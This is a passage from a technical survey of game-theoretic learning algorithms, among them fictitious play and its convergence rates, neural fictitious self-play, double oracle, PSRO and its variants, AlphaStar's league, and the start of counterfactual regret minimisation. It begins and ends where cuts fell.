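Outside zero-sum games, whether fictitious play converges depends on the class of game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved convergence for potential games in 1996. Fictitious play also converges in games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions, and in games where one player has two actions and the payoffs are nondegenerate. In degenerate 2 × 2 games, convergence can depend on how ties are broken. Koichi Miyasawa proved convergence for 2 × 2 games in 1961 under one tie-breaking rule, and Monderer and Aner Sela found in 1996 that it can fail under another. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) constructs two-player games with identical payoffs in which the number of rounds needed to converge grows exponentially with the number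 of actions.

### Shapley's game

In 1964, Shapley published a game in which the averages never settle. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors with different payoffs: the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same action. The game is therefore not zero-sum. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
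| Paper | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Scissors | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players mix uniformly and earn 1 each on average. Suppose the row player starts with rock and the column player with scissors. The column player does better by switching to paper, and the row player then does better by switching to scissors. The loser keeps switching to the winning reply, so the players return to where they started after six switches, without ever reaching the cells where both get nothing.

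With ties broken in the order rock, scissors, paper, the runs between switches last 1, 3, 8, 22, 57, 146 and 373 rounds. Each run is about two and a half times as long as the one before, so a run that has just ended makes up about 60% of the history and shifts the averages towards the actions played in it. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so the latest run's share of the history tends to zero.

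A short calculation confirms that the averages stay away from the Nash equilibrium. A fictitious player always picks the action with the highest score, so the highest score rises by at least what the player earns in that round. A best response to the opponent's average is therefore worth at least the player's average earnings per round. The two players together earn 3 in every round of the cycle, so best responses to their averages are worth at least 3 in total, whereas best responses to the uniform equilibrium mixtures are worth only 2. Each player's average regret still vanishes, because regret can grow only when a player switches action, and switches become increasingly rare. Joint play thus approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

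### Karlin's conjecture and its refutations

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, with a constant that may depend on the game, and the conjecture stood until 2014. Regret-minimising algorithms typically achieve the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, and Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at rate $1/t$.

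Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the version of the conjecture that allows arbitrary tie-breaking. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ actions, and the row player earns 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The row player therefore plays the column player's most frequent action so far, and the column player plays the row player's least frequent one. Scores are integer counts, so ties are common, and adversarial tie-breaking can slow convergence to a rate of $t^{-1/n}$.

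The construction nests small games inside larger ones. With two actions, breaking every tie suitably gives a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. With three, the row player repeats the third action while the column player evens out its own counts. Both players then play a slow two-action run on the first two actions, as if from the start, which adds the smaller game's full gap to the total. Once the row player's three counts are equal, the players repeat the process with a longer run. Each additional action adds another level of nesting.

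This left open the weaker conjecture, in which players break ties in a fixed order or at random. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking, which included their own slow games, suggested the $t^{-1/2}$ rate. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) then proved this rate for games whose payoff table is zero off the diagonal, with ties broken in a fixed order. These games include the matching game, so its slow convergence came entirely from the tie-breaking. In their work on symmetric learning, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the same rate for weighted rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions, provided that both players start and break ties in the same way.

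Wang refuted the weaker conjecture in 2025 with a game in which each player has 10 actions and fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first round, in which both players make a prescribed move. Nine of the actions form three groups, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. While the players use one group, the scores of the next group rise until the players switch to it, and the scores of the third group fall.

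Convergence is slower because the spiral resets. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the highest score rises fastest early on, when runs are short. In Wang's game, play in the other two groups restores the score differences within the first group to those of an earlier stage, so the highest score rises at the faster early pace again when play returns to the first group. The $k$-th turn lasts about $k^2$ rounds and raises the highest score by about $k$. After $K$ turns, the game has lasted about $K^3$ rounds and the highest score is about $K^2$. The ratio of the highest score to the number of rounds, which determines NashConv, is therefore of order $1/K$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

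Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, turned this idea into a recipe that can be repeated. For every whole number $k\ge2$ they construct a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after a prescribed first move. They start from rock-paper-scissors and divide its spiral into phases, each containing one run of each action. Every step of the recipe keeps the previous game intact and adds two kinds of actions:

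- One endpoint action becomes the best response only when a planned stretch of play in the old game has finished. In the first step, stretch $q$ covers phases $q$ to $2q-1$ of the spiral.
- Two groups of reset actions then take over. The first group lowers all the old scores, and the second raises them again until their differences match the start of phase $q+1$, when they would otherwise have matched phase $2q$.

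The old game then repeats much of the same stretch from a higher starting score. The hard part of the proof is choosing payoffs that make each reset action the best response at exactly the right moment and not before. Abernethy and his co-authors developed the construction in dialogue with ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean.

| Actions per player | Rate | Extra rounds for a tenth of the gap |
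|---|---|---|
| 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| 31 | $t^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times |
| $(k+1)^2-5$ | $t^{-1/k}$ | $10^k$ times |

Therefore, no single exponent works for all zero-sum games, even if every best response after the first round is unique. The worst-case rate for games of a given size is still unknown. With $n$ actions per player, these slow games have exponents of order $1/\sqrt n$, while Robinson's proof allows exponents as small as $1/(2n-2)$. There is also no general test for whether a game has Karlin's rate. The slow games have carefully tuned payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how fictitious play behaves in a typical game.

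### Faster variants

Two recent variants of fictitious play are meant to converge at a rate of $1/t$. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) study optimistic fictitious play, in which each player counts the opponent's latest move twice. They prove that the players' summed regret stays below a constant in 2 × 2 zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, which gives the $1/t$ rate. Regret also stayed constant over 10,000 rounds in experiments with 15 actions per player, but this has not been proved for larger games. In the second variant, the players take turns updating, but regret still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ from almost every start in matching pennies, a two-action game.

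In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) change the weight of each new best response. Ordinary fictitious play moves the average strategy a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the best response, whereas their almost greedy version picks the fraction that minimises NashConv. A fully greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from pure rock to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, the best fraction is zero and the players stop moving. The almost greedy version avoids this with a small minimum step. It converges at rate $1/T$, with a constant that depends on the game and can be large. It also has to evaluate NashConv at many points along each step, which takes little computation for a payoff table but a lot for a large game tree.

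### Fictitious self-play in sequential games

Applying Brown's rule to poker directly would require a payoff table with a row for every deterministic policy. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to run the same process on the game tree. To form the correct average of whole policies, they weight each policy's action probabilities by how likely that policy is to reach the information set. If $\bar\pi$ is the current average, $\beta$ the new best response and $\alpha$ its weight, the new average at information set $s$ is

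$$\bar\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{\bar\pi}(s)\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\rho_\beta(s)\,\beta(a\mid s),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way to $s$ under policy $\pi$. This full-width method reproduces fictitious play on the normal form exactly and therefore inherits its convergence guarantee, while the work per iteration grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. Heinrich and colleagues tested it on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. An earlier method that averaged action probabilities without the weights gave noisy results, while the weighted version reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

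The full-width method still visits every position in every iteration. Fictitious self-play, the sampled version, replaces both steps with machine learning. Against opponents who play their average policies, a player faces a Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning can find an approximate best response. Supervised learning can then estimate the average policy from records of the player's past behaviour. In a model of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with about 10 million positions but only 4,000 information sets, the sampled version reached a NashConv of 0.11 in 30 seconds. The full-width method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

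Leslie and Collins (2006) developed the theory behind the sampled version in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*. They proved that, in games where exact fictitious play converges, it still converges with certain errors. Best responses may be approximate if their shortfall in payoff goes to zero, and the averages may contain noise if it cancels out over time. The weight of each new best response must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights sum to infinity.

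### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks. In neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP, each player has two networks, each with its own memory. An action-value network, trained by the deep Q-learning method DQN, estimates the payoff of each action and so supplies an approximate best response. An average-policy network learns to imitate the player's own past best responses. Training proceeds as follows:

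1. At the start of each game, the player chooses the best-response policy with probability $\eta=0.1$ and the average policy otherwise, and keeps to that choice until the game ends. The best-response policy occasionally tries a random action.
2. The player stores every move and its result in the first memory. This is a circular buffer, in which new entries overwrite the oldest, so it reflects how the opponents play now.
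3. If the player is using its best-response policy, it also stores the information set and the action in the second memory. This memory uses reservoir sampling, which gives every entry since the start of training an equal chance of still being there.
4. At regular intervals, the player updates the action-value network from the first memory and the average-policy network from the second.

The first step mixes the two policies because using either one alone would cause a problem. Players who always used their average policies would generate no examples of best-response behaviour for the second network to imitate. If they always used their best responses, their opponents would learn to beat the latest policy instead of the average one. With $\eta=0.1$, opponents mostly face the average policy, shifted slightly in the direction it is moving.

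In Leduc hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the full-width method typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. Heinrich and Silver changed the components one at a time. Training diverged when a sliding window of recent behaviour replaced the reservoir, which fits the theory, since the second network no longer imitated the average over all of training. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 stalled progress. With $\eta=1$, the method becomes ordinary DQN plus a second network that learns from DQN's behaviour but never chooses actions, and neither the DQN policy nor its average approached equilibrium.

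NFSP has no convergence proof. Leslie and Collins's theorem requires the best responses to become exact in the limit, and nothing guarantees that a DQN trained on a moving target will achieve this. Even for the tabular sampled version, Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of computation per iteration is enough. The average-policy network's errors would also have to cancel out over time, but a network that cannot represent the average keeps repeating the same errors. Because $\eta$ stays at 0.1, each player also learns a response to the tilted mixture rather than to the average. Heinrich and Silver take this idea from a continuous-time analysis in which the tilt can stabilise play, but only if $\eta$ suits the game.

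They tested some of these errors separately by adding them to the full-width method in Leduc hold'em. Random actions in the best-response calculation slowed progress, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. When each new best response had a fixed weight, exploitability levelled off. Their agent for limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, used a memory that favours recent behaviour. This is roughly equivalent to using a fixed weight, so the theorem does not cover it.

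## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past best response the same weight, so poor early ones lose influence only as the history grows. Double oracle also collects best responses, but it recomputes their weights in every round by solving a small game restricted to the policies found so far. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for a robot that plans a route while an adversary decides where to put sensors. The robot has far too many routes to list, but a standard planning algorithm can quickly find the best one for any fixed mixture of sensor positions. An oracle is a subroutine that solves one type of problem, and here each player has one that returns a best response to any mixture of opposing policies.

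### The algorithm and why it stops

Each player starts with a population of one or more policies. A round of double oracle then has three steps:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each player may choose only from its own population. The resulting mixtures $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the players' meta-strategies. In a zero-sum game, linear programming finds them quickly.
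2. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the opponent's meta-strategy.
3. If neither response earns more than that player's meta-strategy does, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the populations.

This process ends at an equilibrium in any finite game. If player 1's best response $\beta$ to $\sigma_2$ is already in player 1's population, then $\beta$ cannot earn more against $\sigma_2$ than $\sigma_1$ does, because $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ form an equilibrium of the restricted game. No policy in the full game earns more against $\sigma_2$ than $\beta$, so none improves on $\sigma_1$. If the same holds for player 2, NashConv is zero. Every round that does not end at an equilibrium therefore adds a new policy to at least one population, which can happen only finitely many times because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. In Kuhn poker, where each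 player has 64 deterministic policies, the process takes at most 127 rounds.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, it takes three:

| Round | Both populations | Meta-strategy | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform | 0 | Nothing better |

In the second round, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the restricted game's equilibrium puts all its weight on paper. Exploitability stays at 1 until scissors enters the restricted game, then drops to 0. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.20 after ten rounds.

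Double oracle has to list every policy here because the only equilibrium uses all three. It saves work in games with an equilibrium that uses few policies, which is common when one player has many more policies than the other. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Double Oracle* that if such a game has a single equilibrium, neither player mixes over more policies in it than are available to the player with fewer.

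Exploitability can also rise along the way. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a three-action game. The following payoffs to the row player have the same effect:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both players start with A, exploitability is 1 and the best response is B. Once B is added, the equilibrium of the restricted game plays only B, because B beats A. But C beats B by 2 points, so exploitability rises to 2. It falls to 0 when C is added. McAleer and colleagues extend the example to nine actions, where exploitability rises in every round except the last. Stopping double oracle early may therefore produce a worse policy than the initial one.

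### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle needs an exact best response, which is out of reach in a large game. In the same paper that measured how badly independent learners play with strangers, Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact response with reinforcement learning. Their framework, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, works as follows:

1. Each player's population starts with a single policy that acts uniformly at random.
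2. The program plays the policies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. This table defines the meta-game, a small game whose moves are whole policies.
3. A meta-solver turns the table into a meta-strategy for each player.
4. Each player trains a new policy. At the start of every training episode, the opponents draw a policy from their meta-strategies and follow it to the end. Since these policies are fixed, any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm will do.
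5. The new policies join the populations, the program plays the missing pairings, and the process returns to step 3.

When the algorithm ends, a player draws one policy from its meta-strategy before each game. Filling the payoff table can take a lot of computation, because it has $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. In their Leduc hold'em experiments, McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games per pairing, so a table for two players with 50 policies each would take 7.5 million games, in addition to those used for training.

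Any procedure that turns a payoff table into a mixture can serve as the meta-solver, even a program written by a language model. Several older methods correspond to particular choices. Suppose that the opponent has $K$ finished policies and is training one more:

| Method | Weight on finished policies | Weight on the policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 |
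| Iterated best response | 1 on the latest, 0 on the rest | 0 |
| Fictitious play | $1/K$ on each | 0 |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 |

PSRO unifies these four methods in that they all run the same loop and vary only in which opponents the learner plays against. Their convergence guarantees differ, however. In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response cycles forever, even though its population contains all the strategies that double oracle needs to find the equilibrium.

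Lanctot and colleagues were not satisfied with the Nash equilibrium as a meta-strategy either, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in positions those opponents never reach. They therefore tried meta-solvers that give every policy at least a small share of the games. One of these, projected replicator dynamics, raises a policy's weight in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, then lifts any weight below the minimum. They also built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, which trains a fixed number of levels at the same time. Each level responds to slightly outdated copies of the levels below it, and the program estimates the meta-strategies during play, without storing a payoff table. Deep cognitive hierarchies was the population method that reduced the loss with strangers in laser tag.

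### What approximation does to the guarantee

The stopping proof still gives a bound when payoffs and responses have small errors. Suppose every entry in the payoff table is within $\delta$ of its true value, and the meta-solver finds an exact equilibrium of the table. In the table, no policy in the population earns more than the meta-strategy. The true difference in payoff can exceed the measured one by at most $2\delta$, so no policy in the population gains more than $2\delta$. Now suppose that training always produces a response within $\epsilon$ of the best possible payoff. If it produces only policies already in the population, then no policy in the full game gains more than $\epsilon+2\delta$, so exploitability is at most that amount. For exact payoffs, Dinh and colleagues prove that double oracle with $\epsilon$-best responses reaches an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player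 can gain more than $\epsilon$.

Simulating more games reduces $\delta$, and quadrupling the number roughly halves it. Deep reinforcement learning offers no similar control over $\epsilon$. If training fails to find a better response, the meta-strategy may be close to equilibrium, or training may have missed a better response that exists. A neural network also rarely reproduces an existing policy exactly, so the stopping condition is rarely met. In large games, researchers usually stop PSRO when their computing budget runs out, and exploitability may have been rising at that point.

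### PSRO and neural fictitious self-play in Leduc hold'em

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in two- and three-player Leduc hold'em. Both versions of PSRO reduced NashConv faster than NFSP at first, possibly because their meta-strategies were better than the equal weights of fictitious play. Their NashConv then levelled off, and NFSP ended with a lower value. The parallel version levelled off most clearly in the two-player game, perhaps because its processes work with outdated copies of each other.

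The researchers attribute NFSP's better final result to where in the game each method mixes strategies. A PSRO player draws a complete policy before the first card is dealt and follows it for the whole hand. NFSP's average-policy network can learn accurate action probabilities even for decisions late in a hand, and these probabilities matter a great deal in poker.

Against fixed opponents, the order was reversed, and PSRO earned more than NFSP. The opponents were a random player, a player close to equilibrium, and a deterministic version of the near-equilibrium player that always chose its most likely action. PSRO presumably did better because each of its policies had trained to exploit particular opponents and could react to similar weaknesses during a hand. In the parallel version, NashConv was lowest when the meta-solver spread 40% of its weight evenly over all policies, but 10% worked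 best for exploiting a fixed opponent.

### Exponentially many rounds

The proof that double oracle terminates bounds the number of rounds only by the number of deterministic policies, which grows exponentially with the number of information sets. In practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough to produce strong play, even in very large games. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) gave what they believe are the first proofs that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds.

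In a simple example, one player writes a string of $k$ bits while the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium mixes over all $2^k$ strings, so double oracle has to find every string to reach it exactly. This is a weak objection to the method, because double oracle reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly. After $2t$ rounds, neither player can gain more than an amount of order $1/t$ by changing strategy.

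In a second example, which removes this escape, both players name a whole number below $n$, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both name the highest number. But if both populations contain only 5, the best response is 6, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins just 1. The populations therefore climb one number at a time, and exploitability stays at 2 until they reach the top. Zhang and Sandholm let the players write their numbers in binary with $k$ bits, one bit at a time and without seeing each other's bits. The game then needs only a few states per bit, yet double oracle takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds from a random start. With 30 bits, it takes about a billion rounds to find an equilibrium with a single policy for each player.

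No ties occur in this game, so clever tie-breaking cannot help. However, the game is compact only because different histories lead to the same state. If every history had its own position, as in a poker tree, the description would be exponentially larger. For games with more structure, Zhang and Sandholm have to assume that the starting policies or the choices among ties are as unhelpful as possible:

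| Game | Starting policies | Ties between meta-equilibria | Ties between best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, hidden information, shared states | Random | None occur | None occur |
| Zero-sum, fully observed, shared states | Random | None occur | Worst case |
| General-sum tree | Worst case | Worst case | Any rule |
| Zero-sum tree, fully observed | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case |

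In the zero-sum tree, chance picks one of $k$ positions and shows it to both players. One position is a game of matching pennies. In the others, player 1 can win by playing 1, whatever player 2 does. While player 1 does so, all of player 2's choices in those positions are equally good, and the worst-case rule keeps adding versions of player 2's strategy that differ only there. Player 1 responds with copies of these versions, which sometimes play 0 and so lose to the next version. This continues for at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds. It would stop if players added a response only when it raised their payoff by some minimum amount, because player 2's additions don't raise its payoff. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples still work with that change. Whether double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in a zero-sum tree with ordinary tie-breaking remains open.

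### Mixing inside the game tree

Games with many separate decisions are hard for double oracle because each policy fixes a choice at every information set. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Player 1 picks one of two rock-paper-scissors tables, both players see the choice, and they play one round there. Player 2's policy must specify a move for each table, so there are nine deterministic policies. In 122 of 150 runs from random starting populations, PSRO with exact best responses had to add all nine.

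Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) changes the restricted game so that, at each information set, a player may take any action that at least one policy in its population takes there. If one policy plays rock at the first table and paper at the second, and another does the reverse, the player can use all four combinations and choose new probabilities at each table. An algorithm for game trees, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, solves the restricted game.

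A best response that beats the restricted equilibrium must use at least one action that the restricted game lacks. Each round except the last therefore adds an action somewhere in the tree, so the number of rounds is at most the number of information sets, counting those at the end of the game. This bound holds however the players break ties. In a game where chance picks one of 10 matching games with three actions each, XDO needs 6 rounds. The best known upper bound for PSRO is 118,098 rounds, and the proven lower bound is 21 for a slightly altered version of the game.

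The Leduc results support Lanctot and colleagues' explanation for PSRO's plateau, which is that PSRO mixes policies only at the start of the game. Even with exact best responses, PSRO was still clearly more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after 7, so poor reinforcement learning cannot explain the gap.

Taking fewer rounds does not necessarily reduce XDO's computation, because it has to solve a larger game in each round. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses a version that halves the permitted error in every round. Each halving takes about four times as many iterations, and in the worst case the total work grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The paper's alternative, periodic double oracle, looks for a new best response after a fixed number of iterations, without waiting for an accurate solution. In a sequential version of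 Blotto, in which players divide resources between contests, XDO was still much more exploitable than the periodic method after visiting over a million information sets.

In the neural version of XDO, a player chooses at each information set which of its trained policies will make the next move. The method works with continuous actions, which NFSP can handle only by dividing them into discrete bins. Neural XDO did better than PSRO and NFSP in a version of Leduc with 20 copies of every action, which makes most of the game tree redundant. It was less competitive in ordinary Kuhn and Leduc because solving the restricted game took too much of the training time.

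### Keeping exploitability from rising

The anytime version of double oracle addresses the rise in exploitability. Ordinary double oracle chooses a mixture that is safe only against opponents in the current population. The anytime version restricts one player at a time and lets the opponent use any policy in the full game. Player $i$'s meta-strategy then achieves the best worst-case payoff that its population $\Pi_i$ allows:

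$$g_i=\max_{\sigma_i\in\Delta(\Pi_i)}\;\min_{\pi_{-i}}\;u_i(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi_i)$ is the set of mixtures over the population. In a zero-sum game, the NashConv of the two meta-strategies is $-(g_1+g_2)$. Adding a policy gives the player more mixtures to choose from, so $g_i$ cannot fall and NashConv cannot rise. In the three-action game above, the anytime version responds to the arrival of B by mixing two thirds A with one third B. Exploitability goes from 1 to 2/3 to 0, whereas ordinary double oracle goes from 1 to 2 to 0.

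The method also requires the oracle to return a new policy whenever one is among the best responses. If the population in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, the safest mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, and paper and scissors tie as best responses to it. If the oracle returned paper, the population would not change. Fully greedy fictitious play can also get stuck at this mixture because of the tie. A reinforcement learner cannot easily guarantee that it will return a new policy when there is a tie.

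Finding the safest mixture exactly requires solving a game against all possible opponents, which is impractical in large games. Anytime PSRO instead continually trains one opposing network and adjusts the meta-strategy against it with a no-regret algorithm. The proof no longer applies, because a weak opposing network makes a mixture look safer than it is. In experiments, exploitability still fell much more smoothly than with PSRO. McAleer and colleagues tested both methods on a continuous-action game in which players climb hills. PSRO needed about 5 million episodes to become as hard to exploit as a randomly initialised policy, and Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout. In Leduc with deep reinforcement learning, Anytime PSRO ended up about as exploitable as PSRO.

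*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the anytime method by also adding randomised policies to the population. One randomised policy can replace many deterministic ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population with the uniform policy contains the equilibrium.

### Rates from online learning

Anytime methods limit the damage from stopping early, but their proofs do not bound how fast exploitability falls. Online Double Oracle obtains such a bound by having each player run multiplicative weights over its current population instead of solving each restricted game. In every round, each player also looks for the policy in the full game that would have done best on average since the population last changed. If this policy is new, the player adds it and restarts multiplicative weights with equal weight on every policy.

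Between restarts, the best policy in hindsight is always one that the player already has, so the usual regret bound for multiplicative weights covers the full game. Adding the bounds for all the intervals gives each player an average regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{2T}}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $k$ is the final size of its population and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The NashConv of the average policies is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$. The regret bound holds against any opponent, so unlike double oracle, the method also learns to exploit a player who keeps making the same mistake.

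The rate depends on $k$ and not directly on the total number of policies $n$. Multiplicative weights over all $n$ policies has a bound of $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$, so Online Double Oracle has the better bound only if $n$ exceeds $k^k$. In Kuhn poker, which has 64 policies, its bound is already worse at $k=4$. With $k=10$, its bound is better only in games with more than 10 billion policies. In games that large, the main benefit is that the player doesn't have to store and update a weight for each policy.

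There is also no useful general bound on $k$, which can be as large as $n$. When Dinh and colleagues added policies to random payoff tables, $k$ levelled off at a value that depended on how many policies the equilibrium used. Their method beat double oracle, fictitious play and multiplicative weights in almost all of 15 test games. It needed fewer best responses than counterfactual regret minimisation in Kuhn poker, but slightly more in Leduc poker.

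*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) attributes part of the $k\ln k$ factor to the restarts, which discard what the player has learned about its older policies. A restart is unnecessary because, by linearity, one evaluation against the opponent's average policy gives the total that a new policy would have earned over all past rounds. That total determines the weight the policy would have had if it had been there from the start. For example, if two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would set all three to 1/3.

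This improves the rate to $\sqrt{k/T}$ if the total amount that new policies add to the regret bound grows no faster than $k$. Each time new policies raise the total weight from $W^-$ to $W^+$, the bound grows in proportion to $\ln(W^+/W^-)$, which is $\ln 2$ in the example. The condition holds if no new policy enters with nearly all the weight. Wang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the condition but do not prove that it holds in general.

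The new rate bounds only what players could gain by switching to another policy in the final populations, whereas Online Double Oracle's bound covers switches to any policy. An undiscovered policy could offer additional gain, which an exact best response can measure at the end of a run but the theorem does not limit. In Leduc, where the populations reached about 130 policies, removing the factor $\sqrt{\ln k}$ would improve the bound only about twofold, ignoring constants.

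In practice, the full history can give too much weight to whichever policy has done best so far, so Wang and colleagues discount the history at each expansion. They tested this with deliberately imperfect best responses in Leduc and four-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. In both games, Virtual Double Oracle without the discount was more exploitable than their version of Online Double Oracle. The discounted version did best in both, but the researchers chose the discount for each game after seeing the results.

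### Choosing which policy to add

All these methods add a best response to some mixture, but that response may not be the policy the population most lacks. Diversity objectives therefore reward a policy during training for differing from the existing ones, although a different policy may not be useful. PSD-PSRO, for example, measures the difference between two policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares their action probabilities.

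*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no meta-solver can fully avoid the problem if it uses only the payoffs between existing policies. For any such solver and any $N$, the paper constructs a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which PSRO with exact best responses either never finds an equilibrium or must add every policy first. In some of these games the equilibrium uses only one policy, and a solver with access to the full payoff table would find it within three rounds. This result is broader than Zhang and Sandholm's because it covers every such meta-solver, but its games are arbitrary payoff tables that may have no compact description.

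Their answer, Global PSRO, judges a candidate by what it would do for the population. They define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the population can achieve. Each cycle has two phases:

1. The program forms several mixtures over the current population. One comes from an ordinary meta-solver, and the others are random. A single neural network, which receives the mixture as an extra input, learns a response to each.
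2. For each response, the program estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding it. The response with the lowest estimate joins the population, together with the opposing policy that the program trained to make the estimate.

The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel after 153.6 million steps of play. NeuPL is an earlier method that stores a whole population in one network, and alpha-Rank is a meta-solver based on evolutionary dynamics.

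| Method | Population exploitability |
|---|---|
| PSRO with Nash meta-solver | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO with Nash meta-solver | 0.211 |
| PSD-PSRO with uniform weights | 0.149 |
| NeuPL with alpha-Rank | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |

The diversity objective helped with uniform weights but not with the Nash meta-solver. Global PSRO's advantage seems to come mainly from the selection step, since in Zhang and colleagues' tests, choosing a candidate at random made the results much worse. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with a Nash meta-solver was slightly better, because the restricted game soon resembles the full one. These figures are for the best mixture available in each population, which a player would still have to find. With exact best responses and a Nash meta-solver, Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds,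 but there is no general bound on the number.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large-scale system related to PSRO is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It uses reinforcement learning to train a league of agents, which serves as the counterpart of PSRO's population and includes frozen copies of earlier agents. The main agents train against themselves and against league members, and they play more games against the members that often beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

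These choices violate the assumptions behind double oracle's proof. Opponent weights based on win rates need not form an equilibrium of the league's payoff table, so failing to find a better response no longer implies that the main agents are close to equilibrium. The main agents also keep changing while exploiters train against them, so the exploiters face changing opponents, as in independent learning. No one knows how far an agent trained in StarCraft falls short of a best response, and Dinh and colleagues note that computing even one response at this scale can take hours or days. AlphaStar's league therefore has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, no bound on its final exploitability, and no assurance that a later agent is harder to exploit than an earlier one.

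## Counterfactual regret minimisation

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It places a separate learner at every information set, and each learner shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more there. Unlike fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO, CFR does not need a best response in every round. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe the CFR family as the most popular and, in practice, the fastest way to approximately solve large games with hidden information.

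### Regret matching

The learner at each information set usually runs regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. For every action $a$ it stores a total regret $R^t(a)$, which is what the action would have earned over the first $t$ rounds minus what the player did earn. It then plays each action in proportion to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative:

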